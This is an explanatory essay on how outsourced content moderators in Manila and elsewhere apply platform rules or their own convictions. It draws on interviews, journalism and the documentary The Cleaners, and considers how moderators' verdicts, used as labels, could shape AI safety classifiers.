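# How outsourced content moderators in Manila and elsewhere use their own moral convictions, and what this means for AI safety classifiers

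## What outsourced content moderators do

Commercial content moderation is the paid work of checking what people post on social media against a platform's rules and deciding what stays up. Sarah T. Roberts, an information scholar, coined the term for the professional form of a job that volunteers had done on the early web, according to a 2016 history by Type Investigations. Moderators often work far from the platform's headquarters, in Manila, Nairobi or Phoenix, and many are employed by outsourcing firms. Some researchers and journalists who have talked to moderators report that they apply the rules much as a clerk would, while others report that they interpret the rules through their own religion and politics. How moderators decide also matters to people who build AI systems, because companies train software on those decisions.

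### From a report to a verdict

Suppose someone posts a photograph on Facebook of a bare-breasted woman at a street protest. Software checks it first. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote in a November 2024 account of its priorities that its systems check new posts and remove most of those that break its rules before any user complains. If the software can't determine whether the photograph breaks the rules, it goes to a person. It can also go to a person if another user complains. By 2016, users were flagging more than a million items a day, according to Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of product policy.

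Before a moderator sees the photograph, software ranks it among the waiting items by how much harm it might do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The software also picks the review team. A post in Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines, goes to a Tagalog speaker, but Meta (2022) noted that nudity needs no particular language, so reviewers anywhere in the world can judge it. Pictures can therefore be sent to reviewers from other cultures more easily than text can. Our protester may have posted from Lyon and had her picture judged in Manila by someone who grew up with different ideas of decency.

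*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) gives the fullest description of what happens next. It draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a firm that moderated for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. One of them, under the pseudonym Miguel, logs in to a program called the Single Review Tool and clicks a button to start his queue. The posts come in no particular order: a racist joke, then a man having sex with an animal, then a murder filmed by a drug cartel. Meta says its reviewers' on-screen aids include a searchable copy of the standards, a tool that highlights slurs, and pop-up definitions of certain words. Moderators also see the surrounding comments for some posts, though the picture alone may be enough to judge a nude.

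Miguel decides whether each item breaks the rules and, if it does, which rule it breaks. His decision on what to do with the item, such as delete or ignore, is the verdict. If he rightly deletes a post but picks the wrong rule, the system counts an error against him. He spends less than 30 seconds on each item and reviews as many as 400 a day.

In July 2018, Facebook's vice president of operations denied that reviewers had quotas and said the company encouraged them to take the time they needed (Silver, 2018, *Hard Questions*). Newton found no formal quota in Phoenix either, but managers watched the numbers and asked Miguel to explain himself when his daily count of reviews slipped into the 200s. He could raise his hand and call over a colleague who knew the policy better, but this took more time.

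A quality auditor then checks a small sample of a moderator's verdicts against the answers the company counts as correct. Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 verdicts. A second Cognizant employee judged them again, and Facebook's staff rechecked some of that employee's judgments. This produced an accuracy score, which Facebook wanted to be 95 percent. Moderators who thought the auditor was wrong could appeal, and workers spoke of "getting the point back".

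Miguel thought little of the score. He pointed out that if he and the auditor both left up an obvious heroin sale, his verdict would count as "correct" because they agreed. He had a point, although the later check by Facebook's staff might have caught the sale. The audit measures agreement, and it covers three or four verdicts in every hundred. It can expose a moderator who keeps disagreeing with his colleagues. It is much less likely to reveal a belief that a moderator and his auditor share, and it cannot detect when a moderator reaches the expected verdict for his own reasons.

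Newton's account covers one American site, and a Facebook spokeswoman told him that his interviewees' stories did not reflect most contractors' days. But there is little to dispute about how the review process works, because Silver's own post describes the same queue, the same weekly sample and auditors who are themselves audited.

### Vendors

Cognizant was a vendor, an outsourcing firm that employs moderators on a platform's behalf. By 2022 Meta's partner companies employed more than 15,000 reviewers. Meta's review operation had over 20 sites and covered more than 50 languages.

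Platforms give practical reasons for outsourcing moderation. Posts arrive at all hours, so it helps to have staff in several time zones. Moderators also need to know the local slang. Silver wrote that Facebook wanted Spanish speakers from Mexico, not Spain, to handle reports from Mexico. Money is another reason, though the companies discuss it least. When Newton wrote, the median Facebook employee earned $240,000 a year in salary, bonuses and stock, while a Cognizant moderator in Phoenix earned $28,800.

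Outsourcing also puts a second company between the people who write the rules and the people who apply them. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn write in *Inside content moderation* that staff in richer countries usually draw up most of the guidelines and algorithms, while workers in places such as Kenya or the Philippines handle much of the distressing material. Moderators in Phoenix told Newton that managers at Cognizant, the vendor, discouraged them from raising doubtful cases with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client, and that Cognizant filled gaps in the rules itself. When the standards did not mention erotic choking, a team leader ruled that such pictures could stay unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Moderators who followed that ruling were applying the team leader's judgment rather than Facebook's written standards or their own beliefs.

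### The rulebook

The first written rules were short. Julie Mora-Blanco joined YouTube's ten-person team in San Mateo, California, in the summer of 2006. Type Investigations describes the team's rules as a single sheet of bullet points telling them to remove animal abuse, blood, visible nudity and pornography. For everything else, team members asked themselves whether they could share the video with their family. By that autumn YouTube had a booklet of about six pages, which staff scribbled on and updated every few weeks.

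Facebook began in much the same way. When Dave Willner, later its head of content policy, arrived in 2008, his team worked from a page of rules. He remembered it as a list, "Child abuse, animal abuse, Hitler", and an instruction to take down anything that made you feel bad in your stomach. The following year the company drafted 15,000 words of standards.

After that, the public knows the documents mainly through leaks. A Facebook cheat sheet for freelance moderators came out in 2012. It banned pictures of earwax as too graphic but permitted excessive blood. Willner said that the sheet contained some minor errors. In 2017 the Guardian obtained more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts, which Hopkins described in *Revealed*. A year later an employee gave reporters more than 1,400 pages, the basis of The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political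 Speech*. By then, several dozen Facebook employees were meeting over breakfast every other Tuesday to settle new rules, which went out to moderators around the world. These documents are too different in kind for the figures to show a rate of growth, but a moderator could read all her instructions in a minute in 2006, which was no longer possible by 2018.

In its first page of rules, Facebook had asked moderators to consult their feelings. Ten years later Silver wrote that the company wanted to keep "personal perspectives and biases out of the equation entirely", so that, in theory, any two reviewers would always make the same decision. Much of the rules' added length serves that aim. A detailed manual leaves little to interpret when a rule depends on something visible, such as a nipple. Willner contrasted such cases with bullying, where the decision depends on relationships that the moderator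 cannot see. Bickert gave the example of a person whose colleagues mock her green dress and then post "I love your dress!" on her profile. A moderator in another country who doesn't know these people could not tell from a manual that the comment is cruel.

The platform's rulebook is its set of detailed internal instructions, with definitions, exceptions and worked examples. It can differ greatly from the community standards that the platform publishes for users, which give principles. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (January 2025) compared Meta's new training materials with its public page. On the public page, Meta promised to protect immigrants from "the most severe attacks", but the training materials marked "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as allowed. They also allowed "Migrants are no better than vomit" but told moderators to remove "Muslims make me want to throw up", on the ground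 that the second sentence accuses a group of causing sickness.

A moderator who leaves such posts up could easily look like a bigot to someone who has read only the public page, even though the moderator was following instructions. Miguel found "Autistic people should be sterilized" offensive but left it up because the policy at the time did not treat autism as a protected characteristic. The instructions can also be wrong. The materials that The Intercept published marked an anti-transgender insult beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl as allowed, and a Meta spokesman later said the company had meant it as an example of what to remove.

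Platforms keep their rulebooks confidential for several reasons, according to Willner and others who spoke to Type Investigations. They want to protect their methods, limit their legal exposure and be free to change policy quickly. They also fear that users would study the exact wording to get around the rules. This secrecy seriously hinders research on moderators, because researchers can't tell whether a decision departed from the rulebook unless they know what the rulebook said that week.

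### Why the Philippines

Spain ruled the Philippines from the sixteenth century until 1898 and left it largely Catholic. The United States then governed the country until independence in 1946 and made English the language of the public schools. English is still an official language, and generations of Filipinos have grown up with American films, brands and slang. When American companies began moving telephone support overseas, they found workers there who could talk to their customers and cost far less than workers at home.

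Content moderation moved to the Philippines, where call centres already had offices, recruiters and a night shift that matched the American day. Some vendors later advertised Filipino values as a qualification for the job. Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew*, a review of Roberts's book *Behind the Screen*, notes that her Filipino interviewees took moderation work when better call-centre jobs were not available. Roberts met a group of them in Quezon City, part of Metro Manila, near a monument to outsourcing workers.

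Industry figures give indirect evidence of the wage gap. IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing association, reports revenue of about $20,100 for each full-time worker in contact centres and business processes. That revenue has to cover wages, rent, equipment and profit, yet it is well below what Cognizant paid a moderator in Phoenix in 2019.

Philippine outsourcing, of which moderation is only a part, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in US$40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). About 1.68 million of them work in the contact-centre and business-process segment. IBPAP lists "trust and safety", the industry's term for moderation and related work, as one of that segment's five established services. Most of the others answer calls or keep accounts for banks, shops and health companies.

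A worldwide count of moderators is harder to find. The often-repeated figure of "well over 100,000" is an estimate that Hemanshu Nigam, an online-safety consultant, gave Type Investigations in 2016, and it is now out of date. Facebook alone went from 4,500 moderators in early 2017 to about 15,000 at the end of 2018. Meta has since begun to replace reviewers with AI, which did half of its content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

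### Rule, conviction or haste

In 2012 a Syrian protester, Dana Bakdounes, posted on Facebook a picture of herself with a sign calling for equal rights for women. She wore a tank top and no veil. Conservative users reported the photograph as obscene, and a moderator removed it. Facebook apologised after a public outcry and called the removal a mistake.

We can't tell from the deletion alone what kind of mistake the moderator made. The moderator may have misread a rule about nudity, or may have had only a few seconds and clicked after seeing a complaint of obscenity. The moderator may also have agreed with the complainants that a woman should not show her hair and shoulders. The deletion would then be a matter of conviction, meaning a moral, religious or political belief that a moderator holds independently of the rulebook.

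Moderators can also disagree about what a video shows. Around 2008, YouTube's moderators in India left up a video of two boys fighting inside a ring of students because they thought the fighters were adults. The guidelines prohibited footage of minors fighting for entertainment. Mora-Blanco, in California, saw children, and the video was taken down. Both offices accepted the rule, so their disagreement need not have involved moral beliefs.

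A moderator may delete a picture because of the rule, personal conviction, or something else, such as haste, a local instruction or a different reading of a face. The reason may matter little to the person who posted the picture, but it matters more for software that learns from the deletion. Meta says that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology.

When developers use a moderator's verdict on an item to train or test a model, the verdict becomes a label. With enough labels, they can build a safety classifier, a model that sorts content into allowed and disallowed. Developers also use refusal labels, which mark that a chatbot should decline a request or that one of two answers is safer, to teach a chatbot when to refuse or to test whether it does.

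If the moderators in an office delete pictures because of a conviction they share, a classifier trained on their decisions may learn that conviction along with the platform's rules. Hasty errors are more likely to include both wrongly deleted and wrongly kept pictures, and so to partly cancel out, unless tired moderators all make the same guess, such as that deleting is safer.

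## Interviews with moderators in Manila

A deletion doesn't show why the moderator made it, so several researchers and reporters have interviewed moderators in person. Sarah T. Roberts, one of the early ones, recalls in her dissertation, *Behind the Screen* (2014), that she read a short New York Times article in the summer of 2010, when she was a doctoral student in Illinois. It was about Caleris, a call centre in rural Iowa whose staff screened strangers' uploads. She asked her professors and fellow students whether they had heard of such work. Nobody had, and many assumed that computers did it.

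Roberts began interviewing moderators in 2012. Her book *Behind the Screen* (2019), which shares its title with her dissertation, draws on eight years of fieldwork and includes a chapter on Manila.

### Five moderators in Eastwood City

Roberts interviewed five moderators for that chapter, according to a review by H. Guney Akgul, a doctoral candidate in political science. They worked in Eastwood City, one of the special economic zones that attract foreign companies with tax exemptions and a reliable power supply. Roberts met them in a branch of the Coffee Bean & Tea Leaf there, according to Jacobin.

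The interviews probably took place between late 2014 and the middle of 2016. When the journalist Adrian Chen talked to Roberts in October 2014 for *The Internet's Invisible Sin-Eaters*, she mentioned only her own interviews in Silicon Valley and elsewhere in North America. By September 2016, she had written in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Cleans Up the Internet?* that she had also interviewed contractors in Manila who moderated for a major dating app.

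The five moderators checked the app's profiles and also answered calls. Unlike Facebook's moderators in Phoenix, they had a formal quota. "We have a quota, it's like 150 [tickets] per hour," a young worker called Drake Pineda told Roberts. That is one ticket every 24 seconds. A colleague remembered when the quota was 100. The moderators partly attributed the increase to a cheaper service in India, and their team had shrunk from 105 people to 24.

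The remarks that Akgul reports from dating app moderators in Eastwood City are about speed and lost jobs. He gives no example of a moderator who deleted a profile because it offended her Catholic faith, or who left one up against her conscience, even though judging how strangers present themselves to possible partners seems like work where religious convictions could matter.

In her essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Roberts lists what her interviewees in Manila had in common with those in North America. They hoped the job would lead to a better one, thought the pay was poor for what they had to look at, and felt they were sparing other people from seeing it. That last feeling is a moral attitude to the job and may well help moderators stay in it, but we can't infer from it how they would judge a profile that the rulebook allows and their church condemns.

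The interviews cover only five people at one app. They can describe what a quota of 150 an hour feels like, but their answers don't show how common any belief is among Manila's moderators, most of whom work for other clients under different rules.

### "Your beliefs, your creed"

Roberts had already written in *Commercial Content Moderation* (2016) that the demands of the employer and the platform override the moderator's own moral and ethical code. She added that a good moderator is invisible, "a worker who leaves no trace". Users who see a racist video on a site assume that it just happens to be there, and don't suspect that somebody reviewed it under a policy and let it stay.

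The first of these claims may describe what companies require or what goes on in a moderator's head when she clicks. Roberts has good evidence for the requirement. She cites a longtime moderator, by then a manager, who told her that the job means putting aside one's personal belief system and morality. The words closely match those of a man she calls Rick Roth in her dissertation. He was 55, lived in Mexico and was a principal of a Canadian firm that moderated news sites and brands' Facebook pages.

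Roth was talking about the December 2012 school shooting in Connecticut. Some of his clients' news sites might support the gun lobby and others gun control, and his moderators had to judge readers' comments by each client's wishes. The challenge, he said, was "putting aside your personal philosophy, your beliefs, your creed". Some people can't do this, he said, and job interviews don't identify them because every applicant claims to be able to. Some moderators left the firm because they could not bear the material.

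The best witness for the thesis also reports that it sometimes fails. Roth managed moderators who worked from home in several countries, so he could see their decisions and resignations but couldn't observe them setting a belief aside.

The other interviews quoted in the chapter come from a Silicon Valley company, where one moderator hated a rule on blackface and had to apply it anyway. None of this evidence comes from Manila, so the chapter should not be cited as a finding about Filipino moderators. But Philippine labour law gives a reason to expect something similar there. *Better in Moderation* (Abuel, 2024) explains that vendors may dismiss workers who miss performance targets, and that Philippine courts have upheld employers' right to set their own standards in good faith. A moderator who followed her conscience against the rulebook would risk her job if the quality audit caught her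 verdicts.

Roberts's chapter includes a case that doesn't fit the thesis well. In 2004 a Texas teenager, Hillary Adams, secretly filmed her father, a family court judge, beating her with a belt. Years later she posted the video on YouTube, whose published guidelines seemed to forbid it, and it drew two million views in two days. For the video to stay up, Roberts wrote, Adams "must have had someone in YouTube's CCM [commercial content moderation] group on her side". If that is right, a moderator put sympathy ahead of a rule. But Roberts inferred this from the video staying up, and she allowed that moderators might have missed it. YouTube may also have made an exception for victims who expose their abusers.

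### The sin-eater

The best-known image of the job, the moderator as sin-eater, comes from another of Roberts's interviewees, whom Roberts calls Melinda Green. In parts of Wales and England, a sin-eater was a poor person who ate a meal beside a corpse and, people believed, took on the sins of the dead. Green was an atheist who moderated comments on an American news site from her home in Los Angeles in 2007 and 2008, though the comparison sounds as if it came from Catholic Manila.

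In the interview, Green brings up the sin-eater while describing how powerless the job made her feel. She said she was "absorbing all of this negative energy" and that it made no difference, because the people whose comments she deleted would just post them somewhere else. When Roberts retold the story to Chen in 2014, she instead presented it as an example of altruism, in which the woman took in other people's filth so that others wouldn't have to. Green did also feel protective of the site's readers.

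Green's account is also better evidence of moderators using their own convictions than any of the quotes from moderators in Manila. Readers often posted Bible verses to tell gay people that they were going to hell. Green, who was married to a woman and called herself "pretty much what these people hate", said she looked for such comments first. "I didn't tolerate that," she told Roberts, adding that someone else might think it was okay.

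The moderator describes the standard she applied as her own, and she expected another moderator to draw the line elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the employer's rules replace the moderator's morals. Her deletions did not necessarily break any rule, since the site may well have wanted those comments gone too. But we would readily call it bias if a religious moderator had left the same verses up because they were scripture.

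Green also recalled having little other guidance at the news site. The volunteer forums she moderated in her spare time had strongly worded guidelines, which the moderators amended as new problems came up. At the news site, she could delete a comment or report it, and she had few people to ask for help. She had more room to apply her own values than Miguel had in Phoenix, where he worked from Facebook's long manual and an auditor checked his decisions.

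### An audience on the other side of the world

A moderator in Manila who looks at an American's dating profile is supposed to ask whether it would offend the site's intended users, not whether it offends her. Roberts calls these users "an imagined audience" because the moderator has to picture them. The moderator has probably never met them, and her picture comes from the rulebook, her training and years of American television.

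In *Digital Refuse*, Roberts (2016) describes what moderators need to know. They must be experts in the taste of the site's presumed audience and understand the culture where the platform is based. They must also know the relevant laws, the platform's rules and the language of the post, which may be their second language. Moderators abroad also have to study another country's racist and homophobic slang before they can recognise insults that use it.

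Roberts compares this to work in call centres, where employees have long had to pass as someone from the customer's culture. In an interview for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, the host, Ethan Zuckerman, heard about transgender call-centre workers who answer an angry American in a masculine voice, then switch to a more feminine one when they want to sell something. By Roberts's account, a moderator's verdict can also be a performance, one that need not reveal what the moderator believes.

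In her account, however, the rulebook doesn't entirely override moderators' own reactions. In the Böll Foundation essay, she wrote that companies also call on moderators to use their own sense of taste, to the extent that it matches the firm's standard. Moderators whose taste agrees with the client's can trust it, but they may not find out where the two differ until an auditor marks them down.

It also suggests another possible reason for removing a photograph like Dana Bakdounes's, which is that a moderator may misjudge what the audience would object to. She might have no objection herself to a picture of a woman in a tank top but delete it because she believes Americans would want her to. Roberts suggests that training people to embody someone else's values can lead to blunders such as the removal of breastfeeding pictures from Facebook, though she doesn't say which moderators removed them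 or why. When such a decision becomes a training label, the classifier learns from one person's guess about what people in another country find acceptable.

### Chen's visit to Bacoor

Adrian Chen watched moderators make this sort of judgment while reporting an article that Wired published in October 2014. He visited an office in Bacoor, a city just south of Manila, where the American vendor TaskUs moderated for Whisper, an app on which people post secrets anonymously. Chen explained in WNYC Studios' *The Unseen World of Content Moderation* that a person in the Philippines saw every post on Whisper. Most platforms at the time reviewed only posts that someone had flagged.

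A whiteboard in the office listed what the moderators were looking for: pornography, gore, minors, sexual solicitation, sexual body parts and racism. Chen watched a moderator named Baybayan scan a grid of posts, open the suspicious ones and delete many of them in 25 minutes. Baybayan then reached a picture of a man's bare torso with the words "I want to have a gay experience, M18 here". Whisper allowed people to confess a hidden desire but not to ask for sex, and the sentence could be read as either.

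In the passage of the Wired report that Chen reprinted, Baybayan treats the post as a problem of interpretation and speaks thoughtfully about how to tell a confession from a request. If religion were deciding verdicts in Bacoor, one might expect to notice it here, because the Catholic Church teaches that homosexual acts are sinful and the rule left the case open. The passage doesn't include his verdict or any information about whether he was religious.

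This scene supports only limited conclusions. Baybayan was talking at his desk to an American reporter, in an office that his employer had chosen to open. Whisper's chief executive had given Chen access because he regarded active moderation as a selling point, according to Big Think's *Meet the 100,000+ People Tasked With Scrubbing Social Media Clean*. A moderator who deleted gay confessions on principle would probably not have said so in front of Chen. Still, Chen watched Baybayan moderate a particular post, and most interviews don't include that kind of direct observation.

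One moderator Chen interviewed had been offered as little as $300 a month, and was making about $500 after many months at another firm. Chen called this a pretty good wage for the Philippines, and the larger vendors offered full-time jobs with benefits. Roberts wrote that an outsourcing job in Manila can be a good professional job in an air-conditioned office. Moderators who don't want to lose such jobs have a reason to give the verdict the client wants.

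Chen found that the work had changed what some moderators believed about other people. Maria, who checked other moderators' decisions at a cloud storage company, told him about two colleagues who no longer trusted anyone to look after their children and sometimes missed work because of it. Green's job in Los Angeles had left her with a similar suspicion of strangers. A moderator who has learned to expect the worst may delete more than she used to. Chen doesn't report whether Maria's colleagues did, though as an auditor Maria would have been well placed to notice.

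### Prayer after the shift

Religion appears plainly in The Washington Post's report of July 2019. It begins with Lester, 33, who had moderated content for YouTube and then Twitter from high up in a Manila shopping mall. A year after quitting, he still went every week to a mall chapel, where a church brother helped him ask God to "white out" the images in his memory. The South China Morning Post carried the story as *In the Philippines, content moderators at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter...*.

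Lester prays because of what the job did to him. Tall buildings remind him of the suicides he reviewed and make him think of jumping. At night he searches for the kind of footage he used to review, and he is ashamed of it. He doesn't say that his faith ever guided his decisions about what to delete.

The decisions he describes left little room for that anyway. He had to determine whether someone was touching a child's genitals by accident or on purpose, and whether footage of a knife across a throat showed a real killing. A Catholic and an atheist would face the same questions. They could still disagree on the answers, as YouTube's teams in India and California did about how old two boys in a fight were, but religion wouldn't be the reason.

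According to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines*, the Post also found that moderators in Manila handled as many as ten languages and made several hundred decisions a day, under accuracy targets that discouraged them from taking breaks. YouTube replied that its moderators review content for no more than five hours a day, but Lester remembered days of up to nine hours. A moderator judging a post in her fifth or sixth language at the end of such a day can make mistakes for many reasons unrelated to her beliefs.

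*Rated SPG* (2024), an undergraduate thesis from a Philippine university, looks at coping more systematically. Nangan, Antaran and colleagues interviewed five people who had each moderated for TikTok for more than a year, and sorted their answers into themes. The themes under coping are support from the employer, support from colleagues, self-care routines and money. Religion isn't among them, though prayer could easily fall under self-care. The sample is no larger than Roberts's group in Eastwood City, and the two studies together don't show how often moderators turn to God, but they do make it risky to treat Lester as typical.

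Nangan and colleagues asked about stress and motivation, so their themes explain little about why a moderator deletes one video and keeps the next. In their introduction, they draw on careers advice for moderators and list integrity as one of the skills a moderator needs, defining it as what allows her to uphold the company's values. Integrity usually means upholding one's own values. A moderator who accepted the company-centered definition could follow rules that conflict with her beliefs and feel that she had behaved well.

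In *Circuits of Care* (2021), Marte-Wood and Dimatulac Santos argue that content moderation is the latest form of a long American dependence on Filipino care workers. In their view, moderators protect the feelings of people they will never meet, much as nurses and nannies from Manila look after other people's families, and platforms keep these moderators hidden. According to *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, the Philippine state and the outsourcing industry call digital workers "new national heroes", a phrase that politicians had earlier applied to Filipinos who went abroad to work.

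This kind of care might have religious roots for some moderators and come from pride in a useful job for others. Either way, it is a reason to do the work. It could also subtly affect verdicts, since a moderator who thinks of every deletion as one more person protected might be more inclined to delete in doubtful cases. But the essay is about who does the caring and who benefits, and testing this idea would require comparing actual verdicts.

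Baek (2022), in *Ignored and Deleted*, takes a harsher view. He describes Filipino moderators as a "racialized media filter" and compares them with the Chinese migrants who built America's transcontinental railway. He asks why the harm falls on them, and his image of a filter, unlike that of a carer, leaves out the moderators' own values. Baek began his research after watching *The Cleaners*, a 2018 documentary about moderators in Manila, and Abuel introduces her subject with the same film. Roberts was an academic adviser to the film, according to a note in Maclean's beside her article *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media*. Any agreement among these works therefore comes partly from their shared connection to the film.

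### Selling shared values

Vendors have used their own account of Filipino moderators' strengths to win clients. Roberts documents in her dissertation that in October 2011 the website of MicroSourcing, a Philippine vendor, praised its moderators for writing good English and knowing Western slang and idioms. In the copy she quotes, the company advertises moderators who can understand Western material, such as an American joke, but doesn't say whether they will find it funny or disgusting.

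The firms that talked to Chen three years later went further. In Marketplace's *The invisible labor that keeps Facebook clean*, he said they told him that people in the Philippines were better equipped to screen content for Americans because of a "cultural connection to the U.S." He put it more bluntly to WNYC, saying the firms claimed that the Philippines, as a former American colony, has a better sense of what Americans find objectionable. Someone also told him that a company had tried India first and given up because the moderators there deleted every picture of a bikini.

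Caleris, the Iowa call centre that Roberts had read about in 2010, made the most explicit claim about morals. Its co-founder Sheldon Ohringer said in a press release that his employees had "value systems [that] tend to align with America's view of what is appropriate". The company advertised itself with red barns and the slogan "Outsource to Iowa – not India". Roth's firm told clients that it did the work itself and did not pass it to cheaper companies overseas, where "sometimes the words get mixed up". Each vendor presented its own staff's cultural background as the right one for the work, but none of the quoted pitches includes an error rate.

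It is unclear whether vendors in the Philippines still cite cultural affinity with the West to sell moderation in 2026, particularly as Meta hands much of that work to AI. In 2019 The Outline's *Colonialism is alive in the exploited tech work force* quoted "strong affinity to Western culture" as a reason companies gave for sending moderation there. The idea was evidently still in circulation in 2024, when Abuel's article listed "cultural affinity to North American markets" among the country's advantages. But her source is a 2022 report by the property firm Colliers, and the sentence is about outsourcing in general, especially customer support.

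The Outline's essay traces Filipinos' affinity with American culture to colonial schooling, which taught that American manners were superior, and argues that companies now profit from it. It uses the scholar Jan Padios's term "Filipino/American relatability" for the sense of kinship that the call centres rely on. But the sales claim leaves out the country's Catholicism, which is older than American rule. A moderator can know American slang well and still hold views on sex that many of Whisper's users would find strict.

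Taken at face value, the pitch is hard to reconcile with the instruction to set one's morals aside. It makes sense for a client to pay for moderators whose beliefs resemble an American's only if those beliefs affect the moderators' decisions.

A vendor could answer that it is selling knowledge of what will upset Americans, which a moderator can have without being upset herself, just as an interpreter can translate a speaker without agreeing with him. That would be a good defence of MicroSourcing's wording, and it fits what Roberts says about the imagined audience. It wouldn't defend Ohringer, whose selling point was that his employees' own values were the right ones.

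A second answer is that the rulebook doesn't cover every picture. Moderators have to decide the remaining cases themselves, and a client may prefer moderators whose instincts are close to its users'. This defence seems to me more realistic, because it matches what Roberts wrote about moderators using their own taste where it agrees with the firm's. But it implies that moderators' convictions affect some decisions, and it depends on their instincts being close to users' in the cases the rules don't cover, which nobody has measured.

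"America's view of what is appropriate" is also not one view. Roth's moderators might spend part of a shift on a very strict Canadian news site and the rest on an American one with different limits. His firm also worked for a Saudi news channel. It hired people in the region and Canadians of Arab background for that work, and even they had to follow separate guidelines. Whisper didn't rely on its moderators' affinity with America either. Its headquarters regularly sent the office in Bacoor a report on American pop culture so that, for example, when Justin Bieber did something foolish, moderators would know that posts about "Justin" were about the singer and weren't bullying a boy at someone's school.

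## The documentary The Cleaners

*The Cleaners* (2018), the documentary that led Baek to his research, covers moderators' religion and politics more fully than the interviews by Roberts and Chen do. The 88-minute film about moderators in Manila was the first by Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck, who are German theatre directors. One moderator talks about keeping sin off social media. Another compares his job to the work of Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, whose war on drugs killed thousands of people. The directors believe that such convictions influence what moderators delete.

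### How the directors found moderators

In March 2013, Facebook users shared a video of a man abusing a young girl 16,000 times before the company took it down. Block and Riesewieck wondered how it had got there and why they saw so few videos like it. They recall in PBS's *Filmmakers Navigate the Secretive World of Social Media Censorship* (2018) that they assumed some kind of artificial intelligence did the filtering until they contacted Roberts. She told them that people did it and that much of the work went to Manila.

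According to a No Film School interview, the directors of *The Cleaners* first planned a play. They gave a lecture in Berlin after an early research trip, the German press reported the story, and film companies began to call.

The vendors were hard to identify because they hid their clients' names. People who moderated for Facebook had to say they worked on the "Honey Badger Project", and the directors needed help from students in Manila to learn what this meant. In *Viele motivieren sich mit ihrer Religion* ("Many motivate themselves with their religion"), an interview by Maier (2017), Riesewieck says that photographs of a student who did research for the directors later circulated with a warning not to speak to her.

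Published accounts differ on how long the research for the film took. In *The Cleaners*, a review for the newspaper The Philippine Reporter, Cabana writes that the directors began shooting in 2015 and spent the first eight months travelling between Berlin and Manila to find companies and workers. Riesewieck told Fortmann that it took about a year to understand the network of vendors (*In the Philippines Content Moderators Cleanse the Sins of the Digital World*). According to the Inquirer's *‘Cyber cleaners’ in PH* (2018), the German crew spent almost a month in the country for research and interviews.

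The directors talked to 15 to 20 moderators, according to the Philippine news site Rappler, and five appear in the film. Block told No Film School that many of them urgently wanted the world to know what they did. A moderator who found the job dull and had signed a nondisclosure agreement had much less reason to meet two foreign filmmakers. The directors then had to choose people who would hold an audience's attention. The five in the film are therefore no more representative of Manila's moderators than Roberts's five in Eastwood City.

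Riesewieck's book *Digitale Drecksarbeit* ("Digital Dirty Work") came out in Germany in September 2017, some months before the film. Its subtitle, which translates as "How Facebook & Co. deliver us from evil", borrows from the Lord's Prayer. südostasien (2019), a German magazine on Southeast Asia, mentions Maggy, a moderator Riesewieck met in Manila, who is proud of how fast she works and suffers from a compulsion to wash.

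### A disused office

Much of *The Cleaners* shows moderators at screens in a dark office, saying "delete" or "ignore" as the pictures go by. They are demonstrating the job in an abandoned moderation office. The directors had found it with its cubicles still in place, and they made a precise copy of the software. By the time the film came out, these moderators had left their employers, which gave them some protection. Cabana points out that viewers never learn that the office is a set, though the directors explained it freely in interviews.

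The scenes were filmed on a set but may still be accurate. The directors told PBS that the only difference from the real job is that the moderators speak their verdicts aloud and explain them. But those explanations matter most for judging whether moderators act on their own convictions. Miguel in Phoenix had to pick a rule from a menu, and nobody asked him what he thought of the picture. A moderator who has to justify a two-second decision to a film crew may give a reason she thought of afterwards, and a striking reason is more likely to be kept in the film.

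The directors probably chose the pictures for the demonstration, since several are well known and two of the people who had posted them, the artists Illma Gore and Khaled Barakeh, also appear in the film. Reviewers sometimes took the moderator on screen for the person who had deleted the original post, but this is doubtful at least for Facebook. In 2016 the company sent complaints to teams in Dublin, Hyderabad, Austin and Menlo Park, according to the Reuters investigation *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016). The list doesn't include Manila, though it may leave out vendors' offices.

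### Sin

One moderator in the film, a devout young woman, spends her days looking at sexual posts. MediaPost's *PBS' 'The Cleaners' Uncovers Secret World Of Social Media's Content Moderators* reports that viewers see her visiting religious sites around Manila as they hear her say, "You need to prevent sin from being out there on social media". Slotek writes in *The Cleaners*, a review for the site Original Cin, that she wanted to quit on her first day and had to learn English words such as "tits" for the job. Later she dreamed of penises, and looking at them became what she calls her guilty pleasure. She says that something like a virus is slowly getting into her brain and that she needs to stop.

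There is no reason to doubt that she thinks of her work this way. But most of the pornography in her queue broke Facebook's rules as well as her church's, and where the two agree, her belief doesn't change the decision. It could change her decision on a post that Facebook allows and her church condemns, such as a joke about a priest or a picture of two men kissing, but none of the reviews describes her judging such a post.

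Cabana complains of "a weird blind spot about the religious culture of the Philippines" because the directors do not follow up when a moderator defines her job as eliminating sin. The criticism is fair. Asking her whether she had ever deleted something the rules allowed, or left up something she thought sinful, would have told us more than the shots of churches.

The change in her own feelings also raises doubts about the idea that faith decides verdicts. The pictures that had shocked her began to attract her, so if her feelings about sex had decided what she deleted, she should have grown more lenient. We don't hear that she did. If her verdicts stayed the same while her feelings changed so much, that would suggest she was applying a rule.

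Other moderators in the film talk about rules more than about sin. *The Tortured Souls Cleansing the Internet of Illicit Sex and Violence*, in The Daily Beast, quotes a young woman who calls approving a nude photo, whatever the context, the "number one grave error" she could make at work. The word "grave" sounds Catholic, but she is talking about mistakes on the job. Another moderator tells the directors that when someone threatens suicide on a livestream, staff may not stop the stream while the person is alive, and that they get into trouble if they do. This instruction would probably trouble a devout Catholic deeply, and many other people too, but the moderator describes it as one that staff follow.

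### Sacrifice

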